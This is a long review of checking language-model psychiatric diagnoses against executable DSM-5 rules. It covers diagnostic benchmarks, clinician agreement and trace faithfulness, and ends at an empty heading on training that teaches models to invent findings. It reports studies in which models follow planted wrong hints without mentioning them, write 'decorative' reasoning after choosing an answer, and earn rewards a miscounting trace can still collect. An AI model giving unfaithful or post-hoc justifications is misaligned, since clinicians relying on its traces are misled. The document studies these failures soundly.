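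| Condition | Closed-world program | Three-valued checker | After the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five symptoms | met | met | met |
| Core symptom | met | met | met |
| Distress or impairment | met | met | met |
| No substance or illness | met | undetermined | met |
| No psychotic explanation | met | undetermined | met |
| No past high episode | met | undetermined | not met |
| **MDD** | **met** | **undetermined** | **not met** |

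The order of the questions affects how many a clinician needs to ask. One false condition is enough to reject MDD, so a clinician who asks first about past manic or hypomanic episodes may be able to rule it out without asking about anything else. If the patient has never had a period of raised energy, they have never been hypomanic, and the clinician can skip the other manic symptoms.

The list contains only questions that could change the diagnosis. This patient's list has no question about suicidal thoughts because she already has five symptoms without them, but a clinician would still have to ask about them for her safety.

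### What the third value costs

Many real records will come out undetermined. Suppose a patient meets the first three conditions, and her record has an 80% chance of settling each of the three exclusions, independently of the others. The chance that it settles all three is 51%. If the chance for each exclusion is 50%, the chance for all three is 12.5%. In the example of 1,000 patients above, the checker would avoid all 160 wrong diagnoses, but it would also withhold the 840 right ones until somebody asked about mania.

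During an interview, a few more questions can supply the missing information. The problem is much harder for researchers who check old records, because they usually can't go back to the patient. A checker can reduce the problem by stating its result conditionally, for example "MDD, provided that she has never had a manic or hypomanic episode". It can also keep the closed-world assumption for facts that a hospital records routinely, such as the medicines it gives. Whoever writes the rules has to decide for each fact whether to keep that assumption.

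Asking patients about their symptoms doesn't always produce the right answer. *Screening for Bipolar Disorder Symptoms in Depressed Primary Care Attenders* points out that hypomania often feels natural to the person who has it, and that people usually see a doctor because of depression. Singh and colleagues tested a three-item questionnaire about manic features. It would rank a randomly chosen patient with bipolar disorder above a randomly chosen patient without it about 79% of the time, but many of the people it flagged did not have the disorder.

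A single "no" may therefore not be enough to change "unknown" to "false". Niktabe and Massoubre found several features that are more common in bipolar disorder, including depression that starts early, frequent episodes, depression after childbirth and a family history of bipolar disorder. None of these is a DSM-5 criterion, so they can't change what the rule returns, but they could help a program choose which patients a clinician should question again.

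### Can models find the missing information?

A language model that conducts the interview can ask for missing information if it detects the gap. Shin and colleagues tested this in DIPSY. They created 115 clinical profiles, five for each of the 23 disorders in the MentalKG graph, and gave each profile three different life stories, for a total of 345 simulated patients. Each profile fully meets the criteria for one disorder.

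Each patient begins with one complaint. The model playing the doctor lists the diagnoses it is considering and asks one question at a time. After each question, the simulator picks the one matching item in the hidden profile, and the patient reveals only that item. If nothing matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies noticing such a problem. The doctor stops when it is ready to make a diagnosis, or after 20 turns.

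At each turn, a program also builds a set of diagnoses compatible with the patient's answers so far. The set contains every disorder at the highest likelihood level that any disorder has reached (high, moderate or low, as described earlier), plus the patient's true disorder. The overlap score is the number of diagnoses in both the doctor's list and the program's set, divided by the number in either. If the program's set is MDD and bipolar II and the doctor lists only MDD, the score is 0.5.

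This set is narrower than the set of all diagnoses not yet ruled out. After the constructed patient had described her five symptoms, MDD would be highly likely but bipolar II only moderately likely, because she had not confirmed any hypomania. The program would keep bipolar II only because it has access to the correct diagnosis. A three-valued checker would keep it without that access, because the rule for bipolar II would return "undetermined".

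The Diagnostic Evidence Sufficiency (DES) score measures how much of the required evidence the doctor collected for its own final diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis is right. The first step is to score the symptoms, with mandatory ones counting double:

SymSat = (2 × mandatory symptoms confirmed + optional symptoms confirmed) / (2 × all mandatory symptoms + all optional symptoms)

The score then averages this with a 1 or 0 for each of the *k* other requirements, such as duration and impairment:

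DES = (SymSat + number of other requirements met) / (1 + *k*)

Suppose the graph treats the two core symptoms of MDD as mandatory and the other seven as optional. The constructed patient has confirmed one core symptom and four others, so SymSat is 6/11, or 0.55. With duration and impairment both met, her DES for MDD is 0.85. Asking her about hypomania would not change that score, because the graph's requirements for MDD do not include ruling out past mania.

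Five models played the doctor in two versions of the test. GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient and judged the interviews in one version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both in the other. Each cell gives the result from the GPT-5.6 Terra version first. The question score is higher when the doctor asks about symptoms that are relevant to its current list and that the patient has not yet confirmed or denied.

| Doctor | Overlap | Question score | Turns | DES | Correct diagnoses |
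|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 15.1 / 10.6 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 74% / 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 7.3 / 6.2 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 71% / 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 8.4 / 6.9 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 76% / 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 19.4 / 18.9 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 41% / 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 11.5 / 10.4 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 46% / 51% |

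Longer interviews did not reliably lead to better diagnoses. Llama used nearly all its turns and still did badly, partly because it asked poor questions. Most models also left plausible diagnoses off their lists more often than they added implausible ones, so they tended to drop alternatives too early.

### Wrong diagnoses with supporting evidence

The most important result for rule checking is that Qwen3 235B gave a wrong diagnosis with supporting evidence in 19% of its interviews, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 30%. These figures leave out interviews where the final diagnosis matched none of the 23 disorders. The three newer models reached a correct and supported diagnosis in 60% to 68% of interviews. They were wrong in 23% to 30% of all interviews, so their share of wrong but supported diagnoses can be no higher than that.

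One of Qwen's patients had bipolar II disorder, like the constructed patient. By the seventh turn, the model was considering only MDD. Two turns later, the patient described taking on extra work and sending people ideas unprompted, which suggests hypomania. Qwen did not follow up on this clue. It kept asking about depression and diagnosed MDD, with a perfect DES of 1.00. The question score would not have rewarded a follow-up, because once a doctor's list contains only MDD, only questions about the symptoms that MDD requires earn credit.

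"Supported" is a much weaker standard here than passing a DSM-5 rule check. Shin and colleagues count a diagnosis as supported if its DES is at least 0.5. For MDD, duration and impairment alone are enough for 0.67, even if the patient has confirmed no symptoms. A program that required five symptoms would reject some of these diagnoses, so the 19% and 30% probably overestimate how many wrong diagnoses would pass a rule check. The judge also assesses duration and impairment from the doctor's own final checklist, so part of the score depends on what the doctor reports.

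The low DES averages are also hard to interpret because symptoms the patient denies add nothing to the score. A doctor who asks about all nine depressive symptoms can still score well below 1 if the patient has only five. A low score can therefore reflect either evidence the doctor failed to collect or symptoms the patient doesn't have.

Two psychiatrists rated the doctors' lists and questions in 46 of the interviews. Their ratings correlated only modestly with the overlap score (0.43) and the question score (0.46). They did not rate the evidence behind the final diagnoses, so nobody has compared DES with expert opinion. The models ranked much the same in both versions of the test, which gives some reassurance about using language models as judges.

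The simulated patients are also more helpful than real ones, although three clinical psychologists rated them as realistic, with averages of 4.7 to 4.9 out of 5. The simulated patients are allowed to play down a symptom but not to deny one that is in their profile, so a doctor who asks the right question will normally get a usable answer. A real patient, by contrast, may sincerely deny a hypomanic episode that she remembers as a good week.

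The simulator also makes a closed-world assumption, because it treats every symptom outside the profile as absent. Shin and colleagues justify this by arguing that each profile already contains everything its disorder requires, so a denial can rule out only wrong diagnoses. That is true for simulated patients built from a complete profile of one disorder, but clinicians have no such profile for real patients.

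## Which clinically important errors remain when every rule is applied correctly?

Even if the patient has answered every relevant question, the extractor has recorded every answer correctly, and the program contains no mistakes, some wrong diagnoses would still pass because several DSM-5 criteria depend on opinion rather than observation. Other serious errors would remain because the criteria define disorders but don't cover what a clinician should do about them.

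### Criteria that need an opinion

A program can work out the symptom count and most of the timing for MDD from the findings, but not whether distress is "clinically significant", what caused the episode, or whether another disorder explains it better. Somebody has to supply each of these answers as a yes or no in the Python programs above.

| Question | Facts that a record can hold | What someone still has to decide |
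|---|---|---|
| Is the distress or impairment clinically significant? | She cries most evenings but has not missed work | Whether this is enough |
| Did a medicine cause the episode? | He became depressed two weeks after starting a steroid | Whether the steroid caused it |
| Does another disorder explain it better? | She is depressed and believes that her neighbours are poisoning her | Whether the belief is part of the depression or of a separate psychotic disorder |
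| Is this a normal response to a loss? | His wife died a month ago, and he has had five symptoms since | Whether he has MDD, ordinary grief or both |

A different opinion about the cause of the symptoms can overturn the diagnosis even of a patient with all nine, which a mistake about one symptom cannot do.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR* (2022) says the distress criterion exists because many disorders have no biological marker or useful measure of severity, so nobody has been able to separate normal from pathological symptoms completely. It calls the assessment "an inherently difficult clinical judgment" and says that clinicians often need information from relatives or other people. The Python program replaces this judgment with a fixed rule that counts any missed work as impairment, whether the patient missed an afternoon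 or a month. A minimum of five days would look more precise, but the programmer would have to choose that number because the manual doesn't give one.

Causes are just as hard to encode. A program can check that a patient took a steroid before becoming depressed, but that doesn't prove the steroid caused the depression. According to the manual, clinicians may also have to distinguish acute akathisia, a restlessness that some medicines cause, from an anxiety disorder. A program that counts this restlessness as agitation records what was observed correctly but attributes it to the wrong cause.

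The manual lists "uncomplicated bereavement" among conditions that are not mental disorders, and a clinician can record it alone or alongside a disorder. No symptom count separates uncomplicated bereavement from a disorder. The descriptive text after each criteria set covers cultural norms and the risk of misdiagnosing people from oppressed ethnic and racial groups. A program built only from the criteria sets omits this information.

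### What DSM-5 says about mechanical use

According to the association's *Desk Reference*, checking off symptoms is not enough to make a diagnosis. The criteria are guidelines, "not meant to be used in a rigid cookbook fashion". A clinician may diagnose a disorder in someone who falls just short of the full criteria if the symptoms are persistent and severe.

A rule check is therefore stricter than the manual. If a psychiatrist diagnoses MDD in a man who has had four severe symptoms for eight months, the program reports an error, although the manual may allow the diagnosis. Studies that measure how many errors a rule check catches should count such cases separately.

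If clinical judgement could excuse every failure, however, the check would be useless. The association says that excessively flexible use of the criteria makes them much less useful as a common language. A reasonable compromise is to require the model to state any shortfall in its trace. If the trace says that the patient has four symptoms, one too few, but that they are severe and persistent, a clinician can accept or reject that argument. A trace that claims five symptoms but lists four is wrong regardless of the clinician's view of the patient. The manual also reserves this discretion for people with clinical training and experience, so a language model that uses it should refer the decision to a clinician.

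### Dangerous traces that pass

An invented trace reads: "All nine symptoms for a month, including suicidal thoughts and a plan to take an overdose. Off work. No exclusions, so MDD." The diagnosis is correct and every rule passes, but the trace includes no response to the overdose plan. The other eight symptoms are enough for the diagnosis, so the suicidal thoughts don't affect the result. The Python program also puts thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under one item, so its symptom count doesn't distinguish them.

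Recommending treatments is outside DSM-5's scope, but it does list suicidal behaviour separately, as something a clinician can record with or without a mental disorder. A program could similarly have a rule that raises an alert for any suicidal finding, whatever the diagnosis. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Decision Tool Anxiety Disorders* describes a checklist for finding patients who need highly specialized care, with a separate item for acute suicidal thoughts and self-destructive behaviour. Raters agreed on that item in 98% of 87 cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.79 out of 1, with a wide margin of error. The program's alert would not measure the danger, so a person would still have to assess the patient.

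An urgent medical cause can also go unnoticed. Suppose a 60-year-old man has had low mood, loss of interest, fatigue, insomnia and poor concentration for a month, along with new headaches and morning vomiting that could point to a brain tumour. The MDD criteria don't include headaches or vomiting, so the program doesn't consider them. If the person answering the questions never thought of a tumour and recorded "no medical cause", the trace passes, because every observation in it is correct and only the conclusion about the cause is wrong. Even the right answer would not show that the case is urgent, because the program rejects MDD in the same way for a tumour and for an underactive thyroid. A list of warning signs would help, but it would have to come from general medicine.

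A check of only the named diagnosis can miss a second disorder. DSM-5 generally allows a patient to receive every diagnosis whose criteria they meet, and such combinations are common. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), only a minority of patients at the Houston site had just one of MDD, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder. A trace that correctly diagnoses MDD in a veteran but overlooks his drinking could leave the drinking untreated. As with persistent depressive disorder, running every rule would catch this, but only if the findings cover more than depression.

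The reverse problem arises when a patient has four severe symptoms but meets no disorder's criteria, because a reader might take "not met" to mean that she is well. DSM-5 has "other specified" and "unspecified" categories for such patients if their symptoms cause significant distress or impairment. A program could suggest these categories whenever every rule fails but the record includes such distress. Knowt's *Key conceptual frameworks and approaches DSM 5*, a set of study notes, adds that missing symptoms should not be a reason to limit anyone's access to appropriate care.

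### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians often disagree because so much is left to judgement. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose from 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the predecessor of ICD-11.

Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. If they had picked diagnoses at random, in the proportions that the doctors used overall, they would have agreed 13% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the doctors achieved:

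alpha = (0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.48

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and Boberg and colleagues follow the convention that anything below 0.67 is poor. Neither experience nor specialist status made a significant difference.

The doctors matched the study's reference diagnoses 66% of the time. They did well on bipolar disorder (94%), obsessive-compulsive disorder (92%) and depression (88%). The other six cases divided them more:

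| Reference diagnosis | Doctors who gave it | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 73% | Depressive disorder, 17% |
| Personality disorder | 72% | Bipolar disorder, 13% |
| Schizophrenia, case 3 | 54% | Bipolar disorder, 25% |
| Schizophrenia, case 2 | 43% | Personality disorder, 45% |
| Schizotypal disorder | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder, 21% |
| Schizophrenia, case 1 | 37% | Obsessive-compulsive disorder, 41% |

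A program could reduce some of this disagreement. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors often focused on a striking symptom, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which take priority under ICD-10. A program would apply that priority every time, but it couldn't determine whether a strange belief is an obsession or a delusion. The doctors in the study were not told to go through the criteria systematically, so the results don't show how much they would disagree if they did.

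Agreement on real patients may be lower, because two clinicians can ask different questions and hear different answers. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions in their usual way, then filled in a computer-assisted checklist of the criteria. The trials measured agreement with kappa, which can be read on the same scale as alpha. Kappa was 0.28 for MDD in adults, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across sites. It was 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder and 0.67 for PTSD.

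Clinicians in Houston diagnosed MDD in an estimated 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25, so when one clinician diagnosed MDD, the other did so only about 52% of the time.

The clinicians who disagreed were not always judging the same facts. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient may have changed between interviews. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the example of two clinicians who both diagnose PTSD in a patient, but one also diagnoses MDD, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, while the other attributes all the symptoms to PTSD.

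Other studies have found better agreement. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, pooled results from 93 studies and found kappas from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But results varied widely between studies, and none of the pooled results was for depression. The DSM-III trials had an overall kappa of 0.72, but both clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients.

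### What this means for a reference diagnosis

Disagreement among clinicians limits how well any model can score. Suppose researchers tested a model on Boberg and colleagues' nine cases and took each reference diagnosis from one randomly chosen doctor. The model would do best by giving the most common diagnosis for each case, but it would still score only about 66% on average, and any higher score would be due to luck.

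A majority vote among the doctors would make the reference diagnoses more stable, but not necessarily right. It would label one schizophrenia case as obsessive-compulsive disorder and another as a personality disorder, contradicting the specialists who wrote and reviewed the cases. Boberg and colleagues don't treat the specialists' diagnoses as definitive either.

When a trace passes a rule check but conflicts with the reference diagnosis, the reference may be wrong. Researchers can make such conflicts easier to interpret by having several clinicians diagnose each patient independently and reporting how often they agree. They should also record each clinician's judgments about cause, clinical significance and alternative explanations, because a single label such as "not MDD" doesn't show whether the clinician found too few symptoms or attributed them to a medicine.

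### Lessons from computer-scored interviews

Researchers were comparing fixed rules with clinicians long before language models existed. *Measuring psychiatric disorder in the community* (1992) describes it as customary to replace clinical judgements with rules when standardizing the definition of a case. Large surveys often rely on lay interviewers. The Diagnostic Interview Schedule (DIS) and the later Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) have scripted questions, and fixed rules turn the answers into diagnoses. OPCRIT is a checklist of about 90 items that a trained person fills in, often from hospital notes. A program then applies the criteria of 12 diagnostic systems.

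The program and the clinicians used much the same information in two comparisons. In *Comparison of Composite International Diagnostic Interview and clinical DSM‐III‐R criteria checklist diagnoses*, Janca, Robins and colleagues (1992) had psychiatrists score the criteria while watching CIDI interviews or after conducting them. In *Concurrent validity of the OPCRIT diagnostic system*, Craddock, Asherson and colleagues (1996) had two clinicians supply the OPCRIT ratings and also agree on their own diagnoses.

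Three other comparisons used separate sources. *A comparison of the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and clinical diagnosis* (1987) compared DIS results with the diagnoses in patients' charts. *A general population comparison of the Composite International Diagnostic Interview* (Brugha, Jenkins and colleagues, 2001) compared each person's CIDI interview with a separate clinical interview. *Schizoaffective Disorder in an acute psychiatric unit* (Singh and Subramaney, 2016) compared OPCRIT results from hospital records with the treating clinicians' diagnoses.

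| Study | Program | Information | People | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janca and colleagues | CIDI | Shared | 20 | 0.78 overall, 0.84 for depressive disorders |
| Craddock and colleagues | OPCRIT | Shared | 100 | Described as good to excellent |
| *A comparison of the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and clinical diagnosis* | DIS | Separate | 220 | 0.14 on average |
| Brugha and colleagues | CIDI | Separate | 172 | 0.15 for depression |
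| Singh and Subramaney | OPCRIT | Separate | 45 | About 0 for schizoaffective disorder |

Fixed rules seem to reproduce clinicians' diagnoses well when clinicians supply the facts or hear the same interview. But the evidence is thin, because one of the two studies was very small and the other compared clinicians' ratings with their own conclusions.

Brugha and colleagues' study explains the disagreements most clearly. Their participants came from the general population and had reported some symptoms in a screening interview. Lay interviewers read the CIDI questions aloud and could repeat but not rephrase them. In the other interview, SCAN, physicians with psychiatric experience asked further questions until they could decide whether each symptom met its definition. The CIDI identified depression in 25 people and SCAN in six, with only three in both groups.

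The kappa was still 0.15 when the researchers applied the same algorithm to both sets of answers, so the rules did not cause the disagreement. Most people whose CIDI diagnosis was not confirmed by SCAN had also described relevant symptoms to the physician, who rated those symptoms as too mild. SCAN requires a symptom to be distressing, hard to control and excessive in the circumstances.

Judgement affects the findings as well as the final exclusions. Recording fatigue as present involves deciding how much tiredness counts. Two clinicians can hear the same words, record different findings and both believe their record is accurate.

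Brugha and colleagues argue that the clinical interview should be the provisional standard because it resembles how psychiatrists diagnose. They acknowledge that others disagree and that clinicians may apply different thresholds. One of their two physicians confirmed a diagnosis in 59% of the people with any CIDI diagnosis and the other in 42%, although this difference could be due to chance.

Clinicians aren't always stricter, either. *A comparison of self-report and clinical diagnostic interviews for depression* reports low agreement between the DIS and psychiatrists' examinations in Baltimore. According to Brugha and colleagues, the psychiatrists found more depression there than the DIS did. The two interviews were typically almost four months apart, so some people's condition may have changed in between.

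The OPCRIT result for schizoaffective disorder has a different explanation. The records of 12 patients did not show how their mood and psychotic symptoms were related, which is essential for this diagnosis, and the program scored the missing information as zero, a closed-world assumption. The cases were also unusually difficult because the sample included only patients for whom a clinician had at least considered schizoaffective disorder. OPCRIT is still used in research, including in the 2026 study *Integrating biological pathway polygenic scores and trauma in psychosis*, where agreement between raters had a kappa of 0.7.

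### How far the defence of rules goes

Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues defend executable criteria because they are deterministic and every step can be inspected. In their view, language models only approximate the consensus written in the manual. Brugha and colleagues' study shows the practical value of fixed rules. By putting both interviews through one algorithm, they could rule out the algorithm as the cause of the disagreement and look at the symptom ratings instead. Two psychiatrists who disagree about a patient could do the same, and might find that they agree on all nine symptoms but not on whether a steroid caused them.

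Rules applied consistently can still produce inconsistent diagnoses if their inputs are inconsistent. *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability* (Levis, McMillan and colleagues, 2019) combined 46 studies of 12,759 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Some studies used a scripted interview called the CIDI, and others used a shorter one called the MINI. Among women with similar depression scores and backgrounds, the odds of a diagnosis were 3.7 times as high with the MINI. If a woman had a 7% chance of a diagnosis with the CIDI, her chance with the MINI would be about 22%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 46%, because only three of the studies used the CIDI. The MINI's designers also meant it to be overinclusive. Even so, a woman's diagnosis could depend on which interview she received, although both apply fixed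 rules.

A recorded "yes" to "clinically significant" doesn't show on its own whether the answer was justified. Clinicians may interpret the criteria to fit a diagnosis they have already made. *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion on the diagnosis* (2024) reports that clinicians did not change their diagnoses after going through the criteria. Their first impressions may have matched the criteria, or may have influenced how they read the criteria. To guard against this influence in a rule check, someone who hasn't seen the model's diagnosis should answer the questions that need judgement.

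The program should store a reason with each of these answers, such as "clinically significant: yes, because she has stopped cooking and missed five days of work". It can also reverse each answer in turn and rerun the rules, as it can for uncertain symptoms. A clinician who sees "MDD, unless the steroid caused the episode" then knows to look into the steroid before settling on a diagnosis.

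## Does a passing trace show how the model reached its diagnosis?

Suppose a model diagnoses major depressive disorder because the patient is a recently divorced woman who cries during the interview. It then writes a trace that lists five symptoms the patient has, gives their duration and goes through every exclusion criterion. The trace would pass both a rule check and a step-by-step solver like the one in *SymDiag*, even though the model based its diagnosis on the patient's sex, divorce and crying.

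A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that faithfulness should be scored separately, because reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer.

An unfaithful trace may not harm this patient, because if the findings are true and complete, the diagnosis follows from them however the model reached it. The risk is to a later patient who is also a tearful, recently divorced woman but has had a hypomanic episode. A model that starts from MDD may leave the episode out of its trace, and a clinician who trusted the earlier trace would have no reason to expect the omission.

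### Tests on medical questions

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cue and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, then added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
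|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may have treated it as an instruction. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B, the models wrongly chose B on the next question at most 2% of the time. But psychiatric referrals often contain remarks as direct as the hint, such as "probably bipolar". Claude was open about the hints but still followed most of the wrong ones.

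Afolabi and colleagues also had the models give up to five reasons for each answer and quote the words in the question that supported each one. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they took as likely evidence that the models wrote many of the reasons after choosing an answer.

That evidence is weak because good reasons can be redundant, as when a patient has more symptoms than MDD requires. The study also reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell by two points.

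Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed a detail in the question instead. They negated a finding, swapped "mild" with "severe" or "acute" with "chronic", or altered the patient's age or sex. For 11 open models, they recorded whether the new trace mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
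| Trace doesn't mention the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Trace mentions the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |

In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to one about the chronic form. Llama 3.1 8B still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug.

Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping that answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the evidence against the models comes from their traces. A faithful trace could leave out a new age that is irrelevant to the question. The mountain sickness trace is more clearly flawed because it describes a condition that the question is no longer about.

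Xu and colleagues then damaged the traces by cutting, reordering or altering steps, and had the models continue from the damaged versions. In 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. The models could still see the question, so they may have solved it from scratch. Asking for an answer without reasoning also made little difference for the typical open model, although a few did much better that way.

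The study calls such traces "decorative", meaning that the answer doesn't depend on them. This is a weaker claim than calling them unfaithful, which would mean that they misdescribe what the answer did depend on. Most of the models tested were small. Many examination questions also need only one remembered fact, so written steps may matter more when a model has to count symptoms and compare dates.

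*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports that traces often had less causal influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. One plausible explanation is that models can answer easy questions without working through them. If so, a textbook case of major depressive disorder would be the most likely to produce a passing trace, but that trace would show little about how the model reached the diagnosis.

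### Changing one finding at a time

DSM-5 criteria allow a sharper test, because a program can work out in advance which changes should alter the diagnosis. Suppose the constructed patient's notes now explicitly rule out every exclusion. She has MDD with exactly five symptoms. A tester changes one thing in the notes, runs the rules and asks the model for a new diagnosis and trace.

| Change to the notes | Result of the rules | What the new trace should contain |
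|---|---|---|
| She sleeps well | Not MDD | Four symptoms, without insomnia |
| Her symptoms began ten days ago | Not MDD | The shorter duration |
| She had a hypomanic episode two years ago | Not MDD | The episode and the exclusion |
| She has also lost interest in her hobbies | MDD | A sixth symptom |
| The patient is a man | MDD | The same findings |
| The referral letter says "probably bipolar" | MDD | The same findings |

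Changing the patient's sex or adding the referral remark tests whether the diagnosis depends on cues the trace doesn't mention. Suppose that adding the remark makes the model switch to bipolar II disorder, and the new trace describes a cheerful holiday as a hypomanic episode. Each trace might pass a rule check on its own, but comparing them shows that the remark changed the diagnosis, although nothing about the patient had changed.

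The tester should run each version of the notes several times, because some differences will be due to chance. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models' reasoning was inconsistent even across clinically similar cases. If a model misses MDD in two of 20 runs on the original notes and in three of 20 after the tester changes the patient's sex, the difference is no evidence of bias.

Researchers have already built parts of this test. The MamaBench benchmark, described in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, pairs cases that differ in one parameter, which changes the correct diagnosis, but it covers only one medical specialty. *MENTALBENCH* adds facts that settle the diagnosis in ambiguous psychiatric cases, but it does not collect traces.

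The closest psychiatric experiment varied the sex of the patient and of the patient's partner, which should not matter. In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia, and had ChatGPT-4 fill in two questionnaires for every version.

The model's estimates of mental quality of life averaged 12.8 for men and 15.1 for women, where a lower score is worse, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Scores for eating-disorder symptoms were almost identical (5.65 and 5.61), and the partner's sex had no detectable effect. The data are from late 2023, and the model wasn't asked for diagnoses or traces. Still, the results show that an irrelevant detail can affect one judgement about a patient and leave another unchanged,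 so a tester has to examine each finding as well as the diagnosis.

A model that responds correctly to many such changes bases its diagnoses on the right facts, at least for cases like those tested. Its internal process may still differ from the one in its trace, but clinicians need to know which facts the diagnosis depends on more than they need to know the process.

### Rule checks as training rewards

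Researchers can also use a check to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same case, and each response receives a reward. The three systems below use a method that compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

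EMAD comes closest to using executable diagnostic criteria as a reward. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMAD*, trained it to write reports on Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and clinical data. Its reward has three weighted parts:

R = w₁ × format + w₂ × guideline + w₃ × consistency

The format part is 1 if the report contains its reasoning, a diagnosis and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The guideline part applies rules based on criteria from the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association:

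guideline = 0.4 × category + 0.3 × biomarkers + 0.3 × clinical features

These terms cover the use of standard diagnostic labels without contradiction, the status of three biomarkers (one for the protein amyloid-beta and two for the protein tau), and the assessment of memory, language and two other abilities. For consistency, a language model judges whether the diagnosis follows from the reasoning.

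The table gives results for telling healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment, all in per cent:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Valid format | Consistent with guideline | Diagnosis follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.28 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Format | 91.45 | 97.8 | 74.1 | 69.1 |
| Format and guideline | 92.10 | 97.5 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| All three | 92.82 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 87.6 |

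The two measures of reasoning rose by 17 and 19 points, while accuracy rose by 1.5. The accuracy gain removed about a sixth of the diagnostic errors, but most of the improvement was in what the reward measured directly. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' prompt raised MedLlama's DCS but not its accuracy.

EMAD's earlier training is another reason to doubt that its traces are faithful. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the example reports, and a second component compared its diagnoses with the reference diagnoses. For difficult cases, the system supplied the correct label and revised the reasoning. EMAD therefore learned partly from justifications that a model had written to fit a known answer.

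Two psychiatric systems reward separate steps of a diagnosis, but neither runs the diagnostic criteria as code. *MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to interview simulated patients and sort them into depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, or another condition. *MentalSeek-Dx*, the source of the psychiatrists' review of wrong diagnoses described above, trained a model to name a broad category, list possible disorders and then pick one.

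| System | Scored by rules | Scored by a model |
|---|---|---|
| EMAD | Format, diagnostic labels, biomarkers, clinical features | Whether the diagnosis follows from the reasoning |
| MIND | Correct diagnosis, format, repeated questions, new symptoms found | Symptom analysis, alternative diagnoses, reasons for the next step |
| MentalSeek-Dx | Correct category, rank of the correct disorder, correct final disorder | Nothing |

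MIND's largest reward is for the correct diagnosis, but a language model also grades each of the three parts of its reasoning from 0 to 2. MentalSeek-Dx earns 1 point if the correct disorder is first on its list, 0.75 if it is second, 0.5 if third and 0.25 if fourth. Its rules are exact, but they only compare the names of disorders with a reference diagnosis, so a trace that miscounts the symptoms of MDD can still earn the full reward.

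Both systems became more accurate. MIND scored 69.0% with one patient simulator and 59.8% with another. Without the reward for reasoning, it scored 65.3% and 56.0%. This is the clearest evidence from the three systems that rewarding psychiatric reasoning can improve diagnoses, although a model graded that reasoning.

Sun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised MentalSeek-Dx's accuracy on specific disorders from 62.8% to 67.6% in the smaller version and from 64.5% to 70.1% in the larger one. Psychiatrists had labelled the test records, so the gain reflects closer agreement with clinicians, not just with another model. The training cases were less reliable because DeepSeek-R1 labelled 15,000 of them and then rewrote each one to fit its label better. This rewriting probably removed some of the conflicting evidence that makes real diagnosis difficult.

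### How training could teach a model to invent findings

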